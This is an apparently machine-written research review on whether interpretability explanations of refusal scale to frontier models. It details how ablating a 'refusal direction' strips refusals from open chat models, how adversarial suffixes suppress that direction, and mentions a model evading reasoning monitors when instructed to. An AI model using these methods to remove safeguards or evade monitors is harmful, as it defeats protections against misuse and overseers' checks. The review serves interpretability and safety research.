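# Do feature-level explanations of refusal and other safety behaviour scale to frontier models?

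## Refusal, features and circuits

A language model refuses when it declines a user's request, usually because the request is harmful. Developers train chat models to do this to reduce misuse. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain neural networks by analysing their internal computations, want to know what inside the model produces refusal. Some explain it with features, which are directions or learned units in the model's internal activity that each represent one property, such as the harmfulness of a request. Others trace circuits, the connected parts of a model that together compute a behaviour. Much of this work uses small models whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download. It is harder to establish whether the same explanations hold for frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, partly because few people outside the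 companies that build them can examine their internals.

### How training produces refusal

A chat model is first pretrained to predict the next fragment of a word across a huge collection of documents. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, usually by finetuning it on example conversations and then by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Refusal comes mainly from post-training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained its o1 and o3 models to refuse. Developers put the written safety policy into the prompt, recorded the model's reasoning and answers, and used a second model to filter out unsafe answers. They then trained the model to give the same reasoning and answers without the policy in the prompt. Afterwards, reinforcement learning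 rewarded the model based on whether it had correctly refused.

Training of this kind teaches a model either to comply fully or to refuse with a short apology, and the boundary between the two can be brittle. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, o3 refused a technical question when the wording suggested bad intent but answered it in full when the wording was neutral. OpenAI therefore changed the reward for GPT-5 to the product of two scores, *h* × *s*. The helpfulness score *h* runs from 0 to 1, as does the safety score *s*, which is 0 for a severe violation of the policy and 1 for none. A severe violation then gets no reward however helpful the answer is, and a bare apology gets little. The model learns to answer harmless requests directly, to give general guidance where the details would be dangerous, and to decline the rest with an explanation and an alternative.

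This complicates explaining refusal, because many experiments treat it as a yes-or-no outcome. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found one direction controlling refusal in each of 13 open chat models. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", and used a separate classifier to detect harmful content. Neither measure has a clear category for a reply that withholds the dangerous part and helps with everything else.

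The developer decides where the boundary between answering and refusing should lie. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), its published rules for model behaviour, has models follow instructions except in specific categories that call for refusal or a safe completion. A model can also be too cautious and refuse a harmless request, which researchers call over-refusal. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained that model so that its refusal boundary can shift to cover more dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk.

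Some requests are blocked without the model refusing them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two products with identical weights. Fable 5.1, the one on general release, has extra safeguards, including classifiers that block some requests about biology and cybersecurity. The model's features can't explain why a classifier blocked a request. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's safe completions without such safeguards, so those scores describe the model itself.

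### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words, word fragments and special characters) and turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The token's residual stream starts as this vector, and each layer reads from the stream and adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all layers pass information through it.

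Each layer has two parts. Its attention part consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head moves information from the residual stream of one token to that of another. Its MLP part (short for multi-layer perceptron) handles every token separately, using a large collection of simple units called neurons. Writing *x*ᵢ for the residual stream of token *i*, one layer does this:

x′ᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)

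new xᵢ = x′ᵢ + MLP(x′ᵢ)

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for each possible next token. It adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process.

Layers only add to the residual stream, so at any depth it is the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Researchers can therefore intervene by adding or subtracting a vector. The stream's individual coordinates have no special meaning, because rotating the whole space, and all the matrices that interact with it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. So interpretability researchers look for directions in the stream instead of reading its coordinates one at a time. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

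Much of what matters for refusal happens at the end of the prompt. Chat models wrap each request in a template, and Arditi and colleagues took their measurements at the template tokens between the request and the reply. The first word of the reply is also informative. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model. Its refusals very often begin with "I", so the paper uses whether the model starts its reply with that token as a stand-in for its initial decision to refuse.

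### Three things called features

The simplest kind of feature is a direction that a researcher computes by contrasting two sets of prompts. To get the refusal direction, one runs the model on harmful requests and on harmless ones, averages the activations (the internal values at a chosen layer and token position) for each set, and subtracts:

r = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests

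Scaling *r* to length one gives the direction, and projecting an input's activation onto it measures how strongly the direction is present. The method takes little compute, but the researcher has to choose the property in advance, and the direction reflects whatever differs on average between the two sets. Harmful and harmless requests differ in both their content and the replies they get, so the contrast alone cannot separate recognising harm from deciding to decline.

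Three interventions turn such a measurement into an experiment. Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs. Directional ablation removes an activation's component along a direction. Activation patching replaces an internal value with the value it took on another input. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) explains patching with a harmful and a harmless request that differ by one word. The reply to the harmful request starts with "I" and the reply to the harmless one starts with "Here", so the effect of patching a value is how much probability it shifts from "I" to "Here".

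*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) offers a possible explanation of why training produces something as simple as a direction. In a case study of OLMo-2, a one-billion-parameter open model, Labunets traced the direction to the training signal on the first token of refusals, and linked its concentration to how repetitively those refusals began. A single direction doesn't account for all of refusal, however. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes distinct directions that produce the same refusal rate but different styles of refusing.

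A researcher who doesn't want to choose the property in advance might start with individual neurons, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

One explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in tiny networks trained to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were always active, the network represented only the two most important. As the features became sparse, meaning rarely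 active, the network stored more of them in overlapping directions. Overlap makes one active feature look like faint activity in others, but sparse features are seldom active together, and the network's nonlinear step can filter out small errors.

If real models do the same, a list of their neurons will not be a list of their features. Whether they do is still uncertain, partly because a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues show this with a single on-off neuron and four features that never occur together, each of which predicts a different next token. The prediction error is about 0.8 if the neuron responds to one feature and about 0.7 if it responds to two, so training favours the neuron that responds to two. More recently, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) has argued that many learned features are essentially individual neurons.

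Superposition was nonetheless the reason for building dictionaries. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites an activation of the first as a sum of a few units from a large learned dictionary. Each unit is called a latent. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, the SAE first encodes an activation *x* into a list of latent values:

f(x) = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

Here *E*, *b* and *c* are learned, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Most of the values come out as zero, which makes the list a sparse code. The SAE then decodes the list back into an approximation of the original activation:

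x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

So latent *i* has an activation value, fᵢ(x), and a direction that it writes, dᵢ. The reconstruction error, x − x̂, is whatever the dictionary missed. Training minimises the squared length of that error plus a penalty on the sum of the latent values:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + …)

A larger λ gives a sparser code and usually a worse reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, training dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion recorded activations.

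A person or another model labels each latent afterwards by looking at the text that activates it most strongly. The label is an interpretation, and the latent may be one too. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether networks are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. In practice, researchers also combine the contrast and dictionary methods. To find refusal latents in two open models, Yeo and colleagues first selected the ten latents in each layer whose directions were closest to the refusal direction, then ranked them by their estimated effect on the output.

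An SAE describes what is present at one point in the model, but not how it got there. Transcoders and crosscoders belong to the same family but differ in what they read and reconstruct. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses per-layer transcoders, with 163,840 features per dictionary, to trace circuits in the open Qwen-3 models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced the crosscoder, which can also learn features shared between two models, in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024).

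| Dictionary | Reads | Reconstructs |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | activations at one place | the same activations |
| Per-layer transcoder | the input to one MLP | that MLP's output |
| Cross-layer transcoder | the residual stream at one layer | MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones |
| Crosscoder | activations at several layers | activations at those layers |

A transcoder feature approximates part of an MLP's computation by linking the MLP's input to its output. This makes it a better building block for a circuit than an SAE latent, although much of the literature calls both "features".

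### Two things called circuits

In one sense of the word, a circuit is a graph of the model's own components, such as attention heads and MLP neurons. *SafeEvo* (2026) looks for refusal circuits of this kind in models that have only been pretrained. When the outputs of the circuit's components were set to zero, refusal rates were between 0 and 0.63 per cent. The experiment included a comparison with randomly chosen components at the same density. This is evidence about where refusal happens, but it shows less about what the components represent, because large components play many unrelated roles, as *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) points out.

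Ameisen and colleagues instead build graphs from features. They train a cross-layer transcoder, put its features in place of the model's MLP neurons, and add an error term wherever the substitute differs from the original. They also hold fixed the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on every other token. The result for a single prompt is an attribution graph, whose nodes are the features, the prompt's tokens, the errors and the possible outputs, and whose links are estimated causal influences. Since a full graph can have millions of links, they prune it, which typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and loses a fifth of the behaviour explained.

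In the Claude 3.5 Haiku study, the model answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote the answer. When Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This intervention was needed to test the hypothesis they drew from the graph, because the graph describes the substitute network, which may reach the same output by a different route.

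In the same study, the researchers hypothesize that pretraining teaches the model many separate kinds of harm, and that finetuning connects these into general "harmful request" features that trigger a refusal. As support, they note that dictionaries trained only on pretraining data had very few refusal features. This finding may still be compatible with the refusal circuits that *SafeEvo* reports in models without any safety training. Ordinary documents contain few refusals, so a dictionary trained on them could easily lack refusal features even if the model has some capacity to refuse.

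Graphs of features combine both approaches, so choosing between features and circuits is partly a choice of how much to explain. A direction may be enough to tell whether a model is about to refuse. Identifying which kind of harm the model has recognised requires something finer, such as a set of latents, and tracing the steps from the words of the request to the first word of the reply requires a circuit. Each addition also introduces more possible errors. For example, latents can be mislabelled, and the graph can miss influence that runs through the attention patterns.

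### What it would mean to scale

The claim that feature-level explanations scale can mean that researchers can run the method on a large model (feasibility), that the method describes a large model as completely as a small one (completeness), or that the description is reliable enough to support a claim about the model's safety (the safety-claim reading).

Feasibility is the least demanding requirement. Contrasting two sets of prompts requires little more than access to the model's activations, and Arditi and colleagues did it on models from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Dictionaries take more compute to train, but Ameisen and colleagues trained them with up to 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku. However, that model dates from October 2024, when Anthropic already described it as lightweight, and frontier models in late 2026 are far more capable.

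The published figures on completeness are low and hard to compare across models. For a small 18-layer model, the largest cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained gave the same next token as the original model on half of the test prompts. They excluded easy prompts by using only those that the original model got right with less than 80 per cent confidence. For Haiku, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successes captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Because the first figure is a rate of agreement and the second is the researchers' judgement, we can't infer the effect of model size from the difference between them.

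On the safety-claim reading, feature-level explanations would have to support claims about requests that nobody has examined. Developers have a practical reason to want this. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when testers told it to, could sometimes evade monitors that read its written reasoning, and concluded that auditing needs techniques that go beyond that reasoning. Anthropic already includes analyses of model internals where its system card discusses how far to trust its alignment assessment. But Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues present their case studies as existence proofs, drawn from a sample biased towards what their tools can detect. A more complete explanation would not necessarily support a safety claim, since even a detailed graph of one refusal gives no guarantee about the next request. An incomplete one could still be useful, because a direction might make a dependable alarm even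 if it leaves most of the computation unexplained.

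## The case for a single refusal direction

The debate over feature-level explanations of refusal largely began with Arditi and colleagues, who were looking for a circuit but found a direction instead. They announced the result in an April 2024 forum post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, and published the full paper that June. Neel Nanda, who supervised the work, later commented on the post that the direction had been a fallback idea. He had considered it standard wisdom that most concepts correspond to single directions, and hadn't thought the paper was a big deal, though by his count it has more than 400 citations.

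### The search for a circuit

In *Refusal mechanisms* (December 2023), Arditi and Obeso described their first experiments, which used Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model from Meta with seven billion parameters. They wrote 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests that all asked how to make something, so that only the object changed. They measured refusal as the model's logit (its raw score for a possible next token) for "Sorry" minus its logit for "Sure". Then they patched activations from the harmful requests into runs on the harmless ones.

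Some of the effects were easy to explain, since patching the object's token in an early layer amounts to changing the object, and patching the last token in a late layer amounts to changing the output. But the researchers also found an effect in layers 5 to 15, at a chat template token just after the request. When they patched the residual stream there, the model refused to explain how to make a pie, and its refusal was still about pies. The patch had changed whether the model treated the request as harmful without changing what the request was about.

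Most of this effect came from attention heads in layers 5 to 10, and six heads contributed the most. With only those six patched, the model offered to help but warned against pies with illegal ingredients. Doubling their contribution made the model refuse outright.

The reverse experiment failed. Arditi reported in a comment that the model still strongly refused harmful requests when the researchers ablated the six heads or replaced their outputs with those from a harmless request. So the heads were sufficient to cause refusal but not necessary for it, and other pathways had to exist. However, the six heads' outputs all shifted in a similar direction between harmless and harmful requests. When the researchers averaged these directions and subtracted the result from the residual stream, the model stopped refusing in the example they published. Perhaps the other pathways also write to this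 direction, in which case a researcher could control refusal without identifying every component that contributes to it.

The larger team then applied several standard methods for locating important components. They found what they call the "rough outlines" of a circuit but gained little insight into refusal, so they turned to features. They now hypothesized that many different harmful requests lead the model to express the same intermediate feature, and that once this feature is in the residual stream, the model writes a refusal.

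### Finding the direction and editing it

Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests to compute the difference in means (harmful minus harmless) at each layer and each template token after the request. Each difference was a candidate vector, and they compared the candidates on a validation set of 32 further requests of each kind.

The researchers chose the candidate direction whose ablation most reduced refusal of harmful requests, provided that adding it made the model refuse harmless requests and ablating it left the model's predictions on harmless requests nearly unchanged. They excluded candidates from the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might do little more than block particular output words. To save compute, they estimated refusal from the probability of tokens that typically begin a refusal, such as "I", instead of generating whole replies.

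Write r for the winning vector and r̂ for the same vector scaled to length one. Directional ablation replaces each activation x with

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

This brings the direction's strength, x · r̂, to zero. The researchers did this at every layer and every token, so that no later layer could write the direction back in. To induce refusal they used addition:

x′ = x + r

They applied this at every token, but only at the layer that r came from.

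An invented example in three dimensions shows what the two operations do. Suppose the average activation is (7, 1, 1) on harmful requests and (4, 1, −3) on harmless ones. Then r = (3, 0, 4), which has length 5, and r̂ = (0.6, 0, 0.8).

Suppose a new harmful request has activation (6, 4, 3). Its strength along the direction is 6 × 0.6 + 4 × 0 + 3 × 0.8 = 6. Ablation subtracts 6r̂ = (3.6, 0, 4.8) and leaves (2.4, 4, −1.8), which has a strength of 0 along the direction. The second coordinate, which might carry the topic of the request, stays at 4.

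A harmless request with activation (4, −2, −3) already has a strength of 0, so ablation doesn't change the activation. Adding r gives (7, −2, 1), which has a strength of 5, the same as the average harmful request.

According to Arditi, ablation blocks refusal better than subtracting r from every activation, partly because the direction's strength in the real models is already close to zero on most harmless prompts. In the example, subtraction would move the harmless request to (1, −2, −7), with a strength of −5, far from the average for either kind of request. When the team tried subtraction at particular layers, they could not consistently both stop the model from refusing and keep its text coherent. Arditi also says that ablation matters only in a narrow band of layers, and that the team applied it everywhere because that was simpler.

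### Results in thirteen models

The 13 models came from five families:

| Family | Developer | Sizes (billions of parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen Chat | Alibaba | 1.8, 7, 14, 72 |
| Yi Chat | 01.AI | 6, 34 |
| Gemma IT | Google | 2, 7 |
| Llama-2 Chat | Meta | 7, 13, 70 |
| Llama-3 Instruct | Meta | 8, 70 |

Arditi and colleagues found the direction using harmful requests from public collections such as AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, and harmless requests from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. For the main test, they used 100 harmful requests from another collection, JailbreakBench, which covers ten categories including fraud, malware, harassment and privacy.

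Each reply got two scores. The refusal score was 1 if the reply contained a stock refusal phrase, and the safety score was 1 if Meta's Llama Guard 2 classifier found no harmful content. The safety score guards against mistaking a broken model for a compliant one. If ablation made a model repeat one word over and over, its refusal score would be 0, but its safety score would be 1.

Ablation greatly reduced refusal across the 13 models. In Llama-3 8B, the average refusal score fell from 0.95 to 0.01 and the average safety score from 0.97 to 0.15. At least 14 of the 100 replies after ablation therefore contained neither a stock refusal nor anything the classifier flagged as harmful. Some of these may have been evasive or useless.

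Ablating the direction had a weaker effect on the Llama-2 models when they ran with their default system prompt, a set of developer instructions placed before the conversation that includes an instruction to avoid harmful content. Perhaps a model can also refuse by following an explicit instruction, through a mechanism that the ablation leaves partly intact.

Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. In one example from the forum post, Gemma 7B refused to list five books about machine learning on the grounds that doing so would be unethical and potentially harmful.

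Ablating the direction had little effect on general ability. On MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects, Llama-3 70B scored 79.8 per cent with the direction removed and 79.9 per cent with it intact. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, where scores fell consistently, by 2.3 points for Llama-3 70B. Arditi and colleagues note that TruthfulQA includes questions about misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss. So the benchmarks rule out broad damage, but they don't show that the direction affects only refusal.

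Other researchers have since reproduced the basic effect. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), ablation reduced refusal of harmful requests from 68 to 20 per cent and left refusal of harmless ones at zero. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) tested whether any sufficiently large edit would change how often a model refuses. In eight models, subtracting each model's own direction reduced refusal by between 0.09 and 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, while random directions of the same size moved it by at most 0.02.

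### From two interventions to a mechanism

The argument for a single refusal direction has this form:

1. Across a wide range of harmful prompts, the model expresses one shared intermediate feature.
2. Erasing that feature blocks refusal.
3. Adding that feature to harmless prompts causes refusal.
4. So the feature mediates refusal, meaning that harmful prompts lead to refusal by way of it.

On this view, the refusal feature is a bottleneck. Requests about fraud and requests about malware may need different processing early in the model, but the results all pass through one direction before they affect the reply. That would explain why ablating six heads in Llama-2 had no effect while subtracting a direction worked.

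The data best support the claim about erasing the direction. Erasing it worked in every model family, on requests that the researchers had not used to find the direction, and with little loss of general ability. The main qualification is the result with Llama-2's system prompt.

The claim that adding the direction induces refusal is also well supported, though less surprising. Arditi and colleagues required the vector they selected to induce refusal on the validation set, so its success partly reflects how they chose it. But in their earlier forum post, they chose directions only by how well ablation worked, and those directions also induced refusal. Arditi acknowledged that the intervention is fairly strong because it acts on every token, including those the model is generating, but he expected a weaker version to be enough.

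The evidence that harmful prompts share a single feature is less direct. The post reports a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. The first component alone separated harmful from harmless prompts, and after a certain layer it coincided with the difference in means. This shows only that the largest difference between the two sets of prompts lies along one direction, though the researchers took it as strong evidence that refusal is one-dimensional. Smaller differences, such as those between fraud and harassment, could lie along other directions and still matter for refusal. The two sets also came from different collections, so some of the separation may reflect how people wrote the requests.

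The success of ablation across ten categories is better evidence, since a direction specific to one kind of request would not have worked on the others. It shows that one direction has this effect, but there may be others. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) contrasts the result with later work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found several independent directions that control refusal.

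Ablation shows that the model can't refuse without some component along the direction, and addition shows that a large enough component makes it refuse. To conclude that the feature mediates refusal, we also need evidence that ordinary harmful prompts raise the feature, and that the amount they raise it by is what produces the refusal. Later experiments test this by setting the component to values it takes on ordinary prompts.

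Arditi and colleagues did have some evidence from unedited models. They studied adversarial suffixes, which are strings added after a harmful request and optimised to make the model comply. The direction remained strong at the request's tokens, which come before the suffix and so can't be affected by it. At the template tokens, where the model is about to reply, the direction was much weaker with the adversarial suffix than with a random suffix of the same length. They concluded that the suffix blocks the transfer of the direction from the request to the end of the prompt. In Qwen 1.8B, the attention heads that contribute most to the direction shifted their attention from the request to the suffix.

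We would expect this if the direction mediates refusal, and here the researchers changed only the text. But a suffix can change many other things in the model too, so the experiment doesn't establish that the model complied because the direction was weaker.

### What the direction represents

Arditi and colleagues use the name "refusal direction" for convenience and make no claim about what the direction represents. They say it may stand for harm, danger or something that people cannot interpret.

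Erasing or adding a direction can't establish whether it represents the harmfulness of a request or the decision to refuse it. Suppose a model first represents a request as harmful, and this activates a separate representation of the decision to refuse. Erasing either representation would block refusal, and adding either one would cause it.

Earlier work had already given a reason to separate them. In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Zou and colleagues looked for a harmfulness direction in Vicuna-13B, an open chat model. They paired 64 harmful instructions with 64 harmless ones and applied principal component analysis to the difference in activations within each pair. The resulting directions distinguished new harmful instructions from harmless ones with more than 90 per cent accuracy.

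Zou and colleagues then added text to the instructions to make the model comply. A hand-written addition worked about half of the time, and an adversarial suffix worked in the vast majority of cases. With both, the directions distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 90 per cent accuracy. The model represented the instructions as harmful even when it followed them, so these directions do not predict whether it will refuse. This is compatible with Arditi's account of suffixes if the model still recognises harm and the suffix disrupts a later step.

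Harmfulness can still influence refusal. When Zou and colleagues added the harmfulness direction, Vicuna's refusal rate for harmful instructions with an adversarial suffix rose from 16 to 81 per cent. On prompts without a suffix, the share of harmless instructions it followed fell from 94 to 86 per cent.

Because of this overlap, commenters on the forum post disputed how much of the work was new. Arditi agreed that inducing refusal by adding a direction was not new. He did consider it new to remove refusal consistently while keeping the model's text coherent, which Zou and colleagues had not reported. Zhao and colleagues (2025; summarised in *Minionese*, 2026) have since extracted a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction at different tokens and shown that they have separable effects.

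### How the model computes it

The post also says that the researchers do not fully understand how the model computes the direction from the text of a request, or how it turns the direction into the words of a refusal.

In a footnote they conjecture why their search for a circuit had yielded so little. Research at the time suggested that finetuning changes a model's weights only slightly. Finetuning seemed to refine existing circuits, or shift activations towards particular subspaces, rather than build new circuits. If models acquire refusal only during finetuning, as they assume, there may be no dedicated refusal circuit. Finetuning would have connected mechanisms learned in pretraining to a new output, and a direction would describe that change more simply than a list of components.

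The paper provides some support for this. Arditi and colleagues found that the direction is already present in base models, which have had pretraining but no chat or safety training. Arditi had suggested in an earlier comment that base models learn a feature for harmfulness, which safety training then makes use of. The assumption that refusal comes only from finetuning is less secure, because *SafeEvo* reports refusal circuits in models that have only been pretrained. Even if the conjecture about finetuning is right, it may not explain why the circuit search failed. The team may have needed better tools, and they proposed tracing circuits made of sparse features as the next step.

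### Larger and differently trained models

The researchers also said they were not certain the finding would continue to hold, since future open models would be larger and developers might finetune them differently. Their data show no obvious limit in models of up to 72 billion parameters, but they tested only open models released by mid-2024.

Ablating the refusal direction has been less effective in some later models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports an attempt on GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Only 4 per cent of refusals on new requests turned into coherent answers. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) tested the Ouro models, which pass their activations through the same layers several times. Ablation cut refusal of harmful requests from 95 to 13 per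 cent in Ouro-1.4B, but only from 98 to 75 per cent in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking and from 95 to 89 per cent in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. Size cannot explain the difference between the two 1.4-billion-parameter models, so their training is the more likely cause.

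## What it takes to show that a feature is causally responsible

Editing one direction can switch refusal off and on, but a large edit may trigger processing that never occurs with ordinary prompts. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) separates four claims that researchers often conflate and proposes a test for each.

### Four claims

| Claim | Applied to refusal | Evidence required |
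|---|---|---|
| Association | The feature is stronger on requests that the model refuses | The feature separates the two kinds of request on new inputs, with the site and labels fixed in advance |
| Control | Editing the feature changes how often the model refuses | The effect at a verified value, compared with the feature's natural range |
| Sufficiency | The value that the feature takes on refused requests is enough to produce refusal | How much of the behaviour that value brings with it when copied into another input |
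| Use | The model's own refusals depend on the feature | How much of the behaviour disappears without the feature, or returns with it |

Association is the easiest claim to establish, because any feature that tends to accompany refusal meets it, including a feature for the topic of the request. Control requires an intervention, but the intervention need not resemble anything the model does on its own. Sufficiency and use are claims about the model's normal operation, so Che and Li test them only with values that the feature has on unedited inputs.

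They start from matched pairs of inputs. In each pair, the target input T shows the behaviour and the comparison input C shows less of it or none. For refusal, T might be a harmful request and C a harmless one with similar wording. Write z_T and z_C for the feature's natural values on the two inputs, and Y(input, value) for the average amount of the behaviour when the feature has that value on that input. The natural contrast is the difference that needs explaining:

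Δ = Y(T, z_T) − Y(C, z_C)

Installation copies the target's value into the comparison input, and removal copies the comparison's value into the target. Each effect becomes a fraction of the natural contrast:

installation = [Y(C, z_T) − Y(C, z_C)] / Δ

removal = [Y(T, z_T) − Y(T, z_C)] / Δ

Downstream rescue uses two edits to the target input. An edit at an early layer changes the feature and weakens the behaviour. With that edit still in place, the researchers restore the feature to its natural value at a later layer and measure how much of the behaviour returns:

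rescue = [Y(after restoring) − Y(after early edit)] / [Y(T, z_T) − Y(after early edit)]

The installation fraction is the feature's sufficiency strength. A fraction of 1 means the copied value reproduces the target's average behaviour. The use strength is the larger of the removal and rescue fractions. Che and Li report these numbers with 95 per cent intervals and set no pass mark.

When the feature is a direction v̂ of length one, copying a value q into an activation x means

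x′ = x + (q − x · v̂) v̂

This sets the direction's strength to q and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. When q = 0, it is directional ablation at a single place.

### Either feature, or both

Two invented models show why sufficiency and use need separate tests. Each has two features, A and B, and both features take the value 8 on harmful requests and 1 on harmless ones. Each model refuses 90 per cent of harmful requests and 10 per cent of harmless ones, so the natural contrast in refusal rate is 80 percentage points.

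In one model, either feature is enough to trigger refusal. Installing A in harmless requests raises refusal from 10 to 90 per cent, which gives an installation fraction of (90 − 10)/80 = 1. Removing A from harmful requests leaves B at 8, so the model still refuses 90 per cent of them and the removal fraction is 0.

The other model refuses only when both features are high. Installing A in harmless requests does not increase refusal, because B is still at 1. Removing A from harmful requests lowers refusal from 90 to 10 per cent, and the removal fraction is 1.

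Feature A has a causal role in both models, but a researcher who tested only installation would conclude that A causes refusal in the either-feature model and is irrelevant in the both-features model. Testing only removal would lead to the opposite conclusions.

Rescue helps with the case that removal misses. Suppose an early edit lowers both features to 1 on harmful requests, and refusal falls to 10 per cent. Restoring A alone brings refusal back to 90 per cent in the model where either feature is enough to cause refusal, but has no effect in the other model.

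| Invented model | Installation | Removal | Rescue | Use strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either feature is enough | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both features are needed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), the source of this logic, describes the two cases as OR and AND gates and says that both can occur in real transformers. The six attention heads in Llama-2 fit the OR pattern, since they were sufficient for refusal but not necessary. Real cases are usually less clear-cut. When researchers disable a component, a backup may take over part of its work. The paper cites a study in which backups made up for about 70 per cent of the lost effect, so removing the component would show only about 30 per cent of its normal contribution.

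It is debatable whether rescue is evidence of use. Heimersheim and Nanda treat restoring a value as a test of whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, and in the either-feature model rescue succeeds for the same reason that installation does. Rescue also shows that restoring the feature can undo damage done earlier in the model. But a feature can have a use strength of 1 even if the model would behave the same without it.

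### A latent that steers the model but explains little

Che and Li applied the tests mainly to a behaviour related to refusal that they call knowledge abstention, in which a model declines to answer a factual question because it lacks the information or the premise seems doubtful. They tested two SAE latents that Ferrando and colleagues (2025) had linked to this behaviour, using Gemma 2 2B-IT, an open Google chat model with two billion parameters. One latent responds to people, films, songs and cities that are familiar to the model, and the other responds to unfamiliar ones.

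Both latents passed the test of association. On 800 held-out entities, the known-entity latent separated known from unknown entities with a score of 0.874, and the unknown-entity latent scored 0.745. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The unknown-entity latent also gave strong control over abstention. Che and Li repeated the published steering method, which adds the latent's direction to the residual stream from the entity's last token to the end of the prompt. The added vector is about twice as long as the residual-stream vector. On 400 questions about unknown entities, steering raised abstention from 33 to 79 per cent.

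They then took 400 new questions of the same kind and set the latent to chosen values at the entity's last token only. The latent's unedited activation on these questions had a median of 4.8 and never exceeded 31.7. Setting it to about 15.5, near the 95th percentile of its natural range, changed abstention from 37.0 to 38.5 per cent, a difference of 1.5 points with an interval from −1.2 to 4.2. Setting it to about 117.8, the value the published steering produces, raised abstention to 49 per cent.

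The fairer comparison is between the 12-point and 1.5-point effects, because only the value differed. Comparing the 46-point effect of steering directly with the 1.5-point effect of the natural value would be misleading, because the two experiments used different questions and steering also edited more tokens. Both comparisons support the same conclusion, but part of the 46 points must come from something other than the size of the value, most likely the extra tokens.

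All of these questions were about unknown entities, so the latent may already have had its effect before anyone raised its value. Installation and removal avoid this problem by exchanging values between questions about known and unknown entities. Across 148 matched pairs, installing the unknown-entity latent's value reproduced 0.12 of the natural contrast, and removing it eliminated 0.07. For the known-entity latent, the fractions were 0.05 and 0.20.

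None of these four effects was clearly different from zero, but the intervals are wide. The interval for installing the unknown-entity latent runs from −0.10 to 0.34, so the latent could still account for up to about a third of the difference. Che and Li did not run rescue on either latent, so they cannot rule out that other components compensated for its removal.

Another experiment shows that the missing information was in the residual stream at the edited site, but that the known-entity latent did not carry it. Across 500 pairs, Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when questions used an entity's common name instead of a rare alias. Copying the entire residual stream at the entity's last token from the common-name prompt into the alias prompt recovered 10.6 points. Copying only the latent's value changed accuracy by −0.2 points.

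### Directions and grammatical features

A latent might give a weak result because the dictionary is poor, even if the idea about the concept is right. Che and Li therefore also computed directions in Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter chat model from Meta, by taking the difference in mean activations between known and unknown entities. A refusal direction is computed from the same kind of contrast.

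| Feature | Model | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
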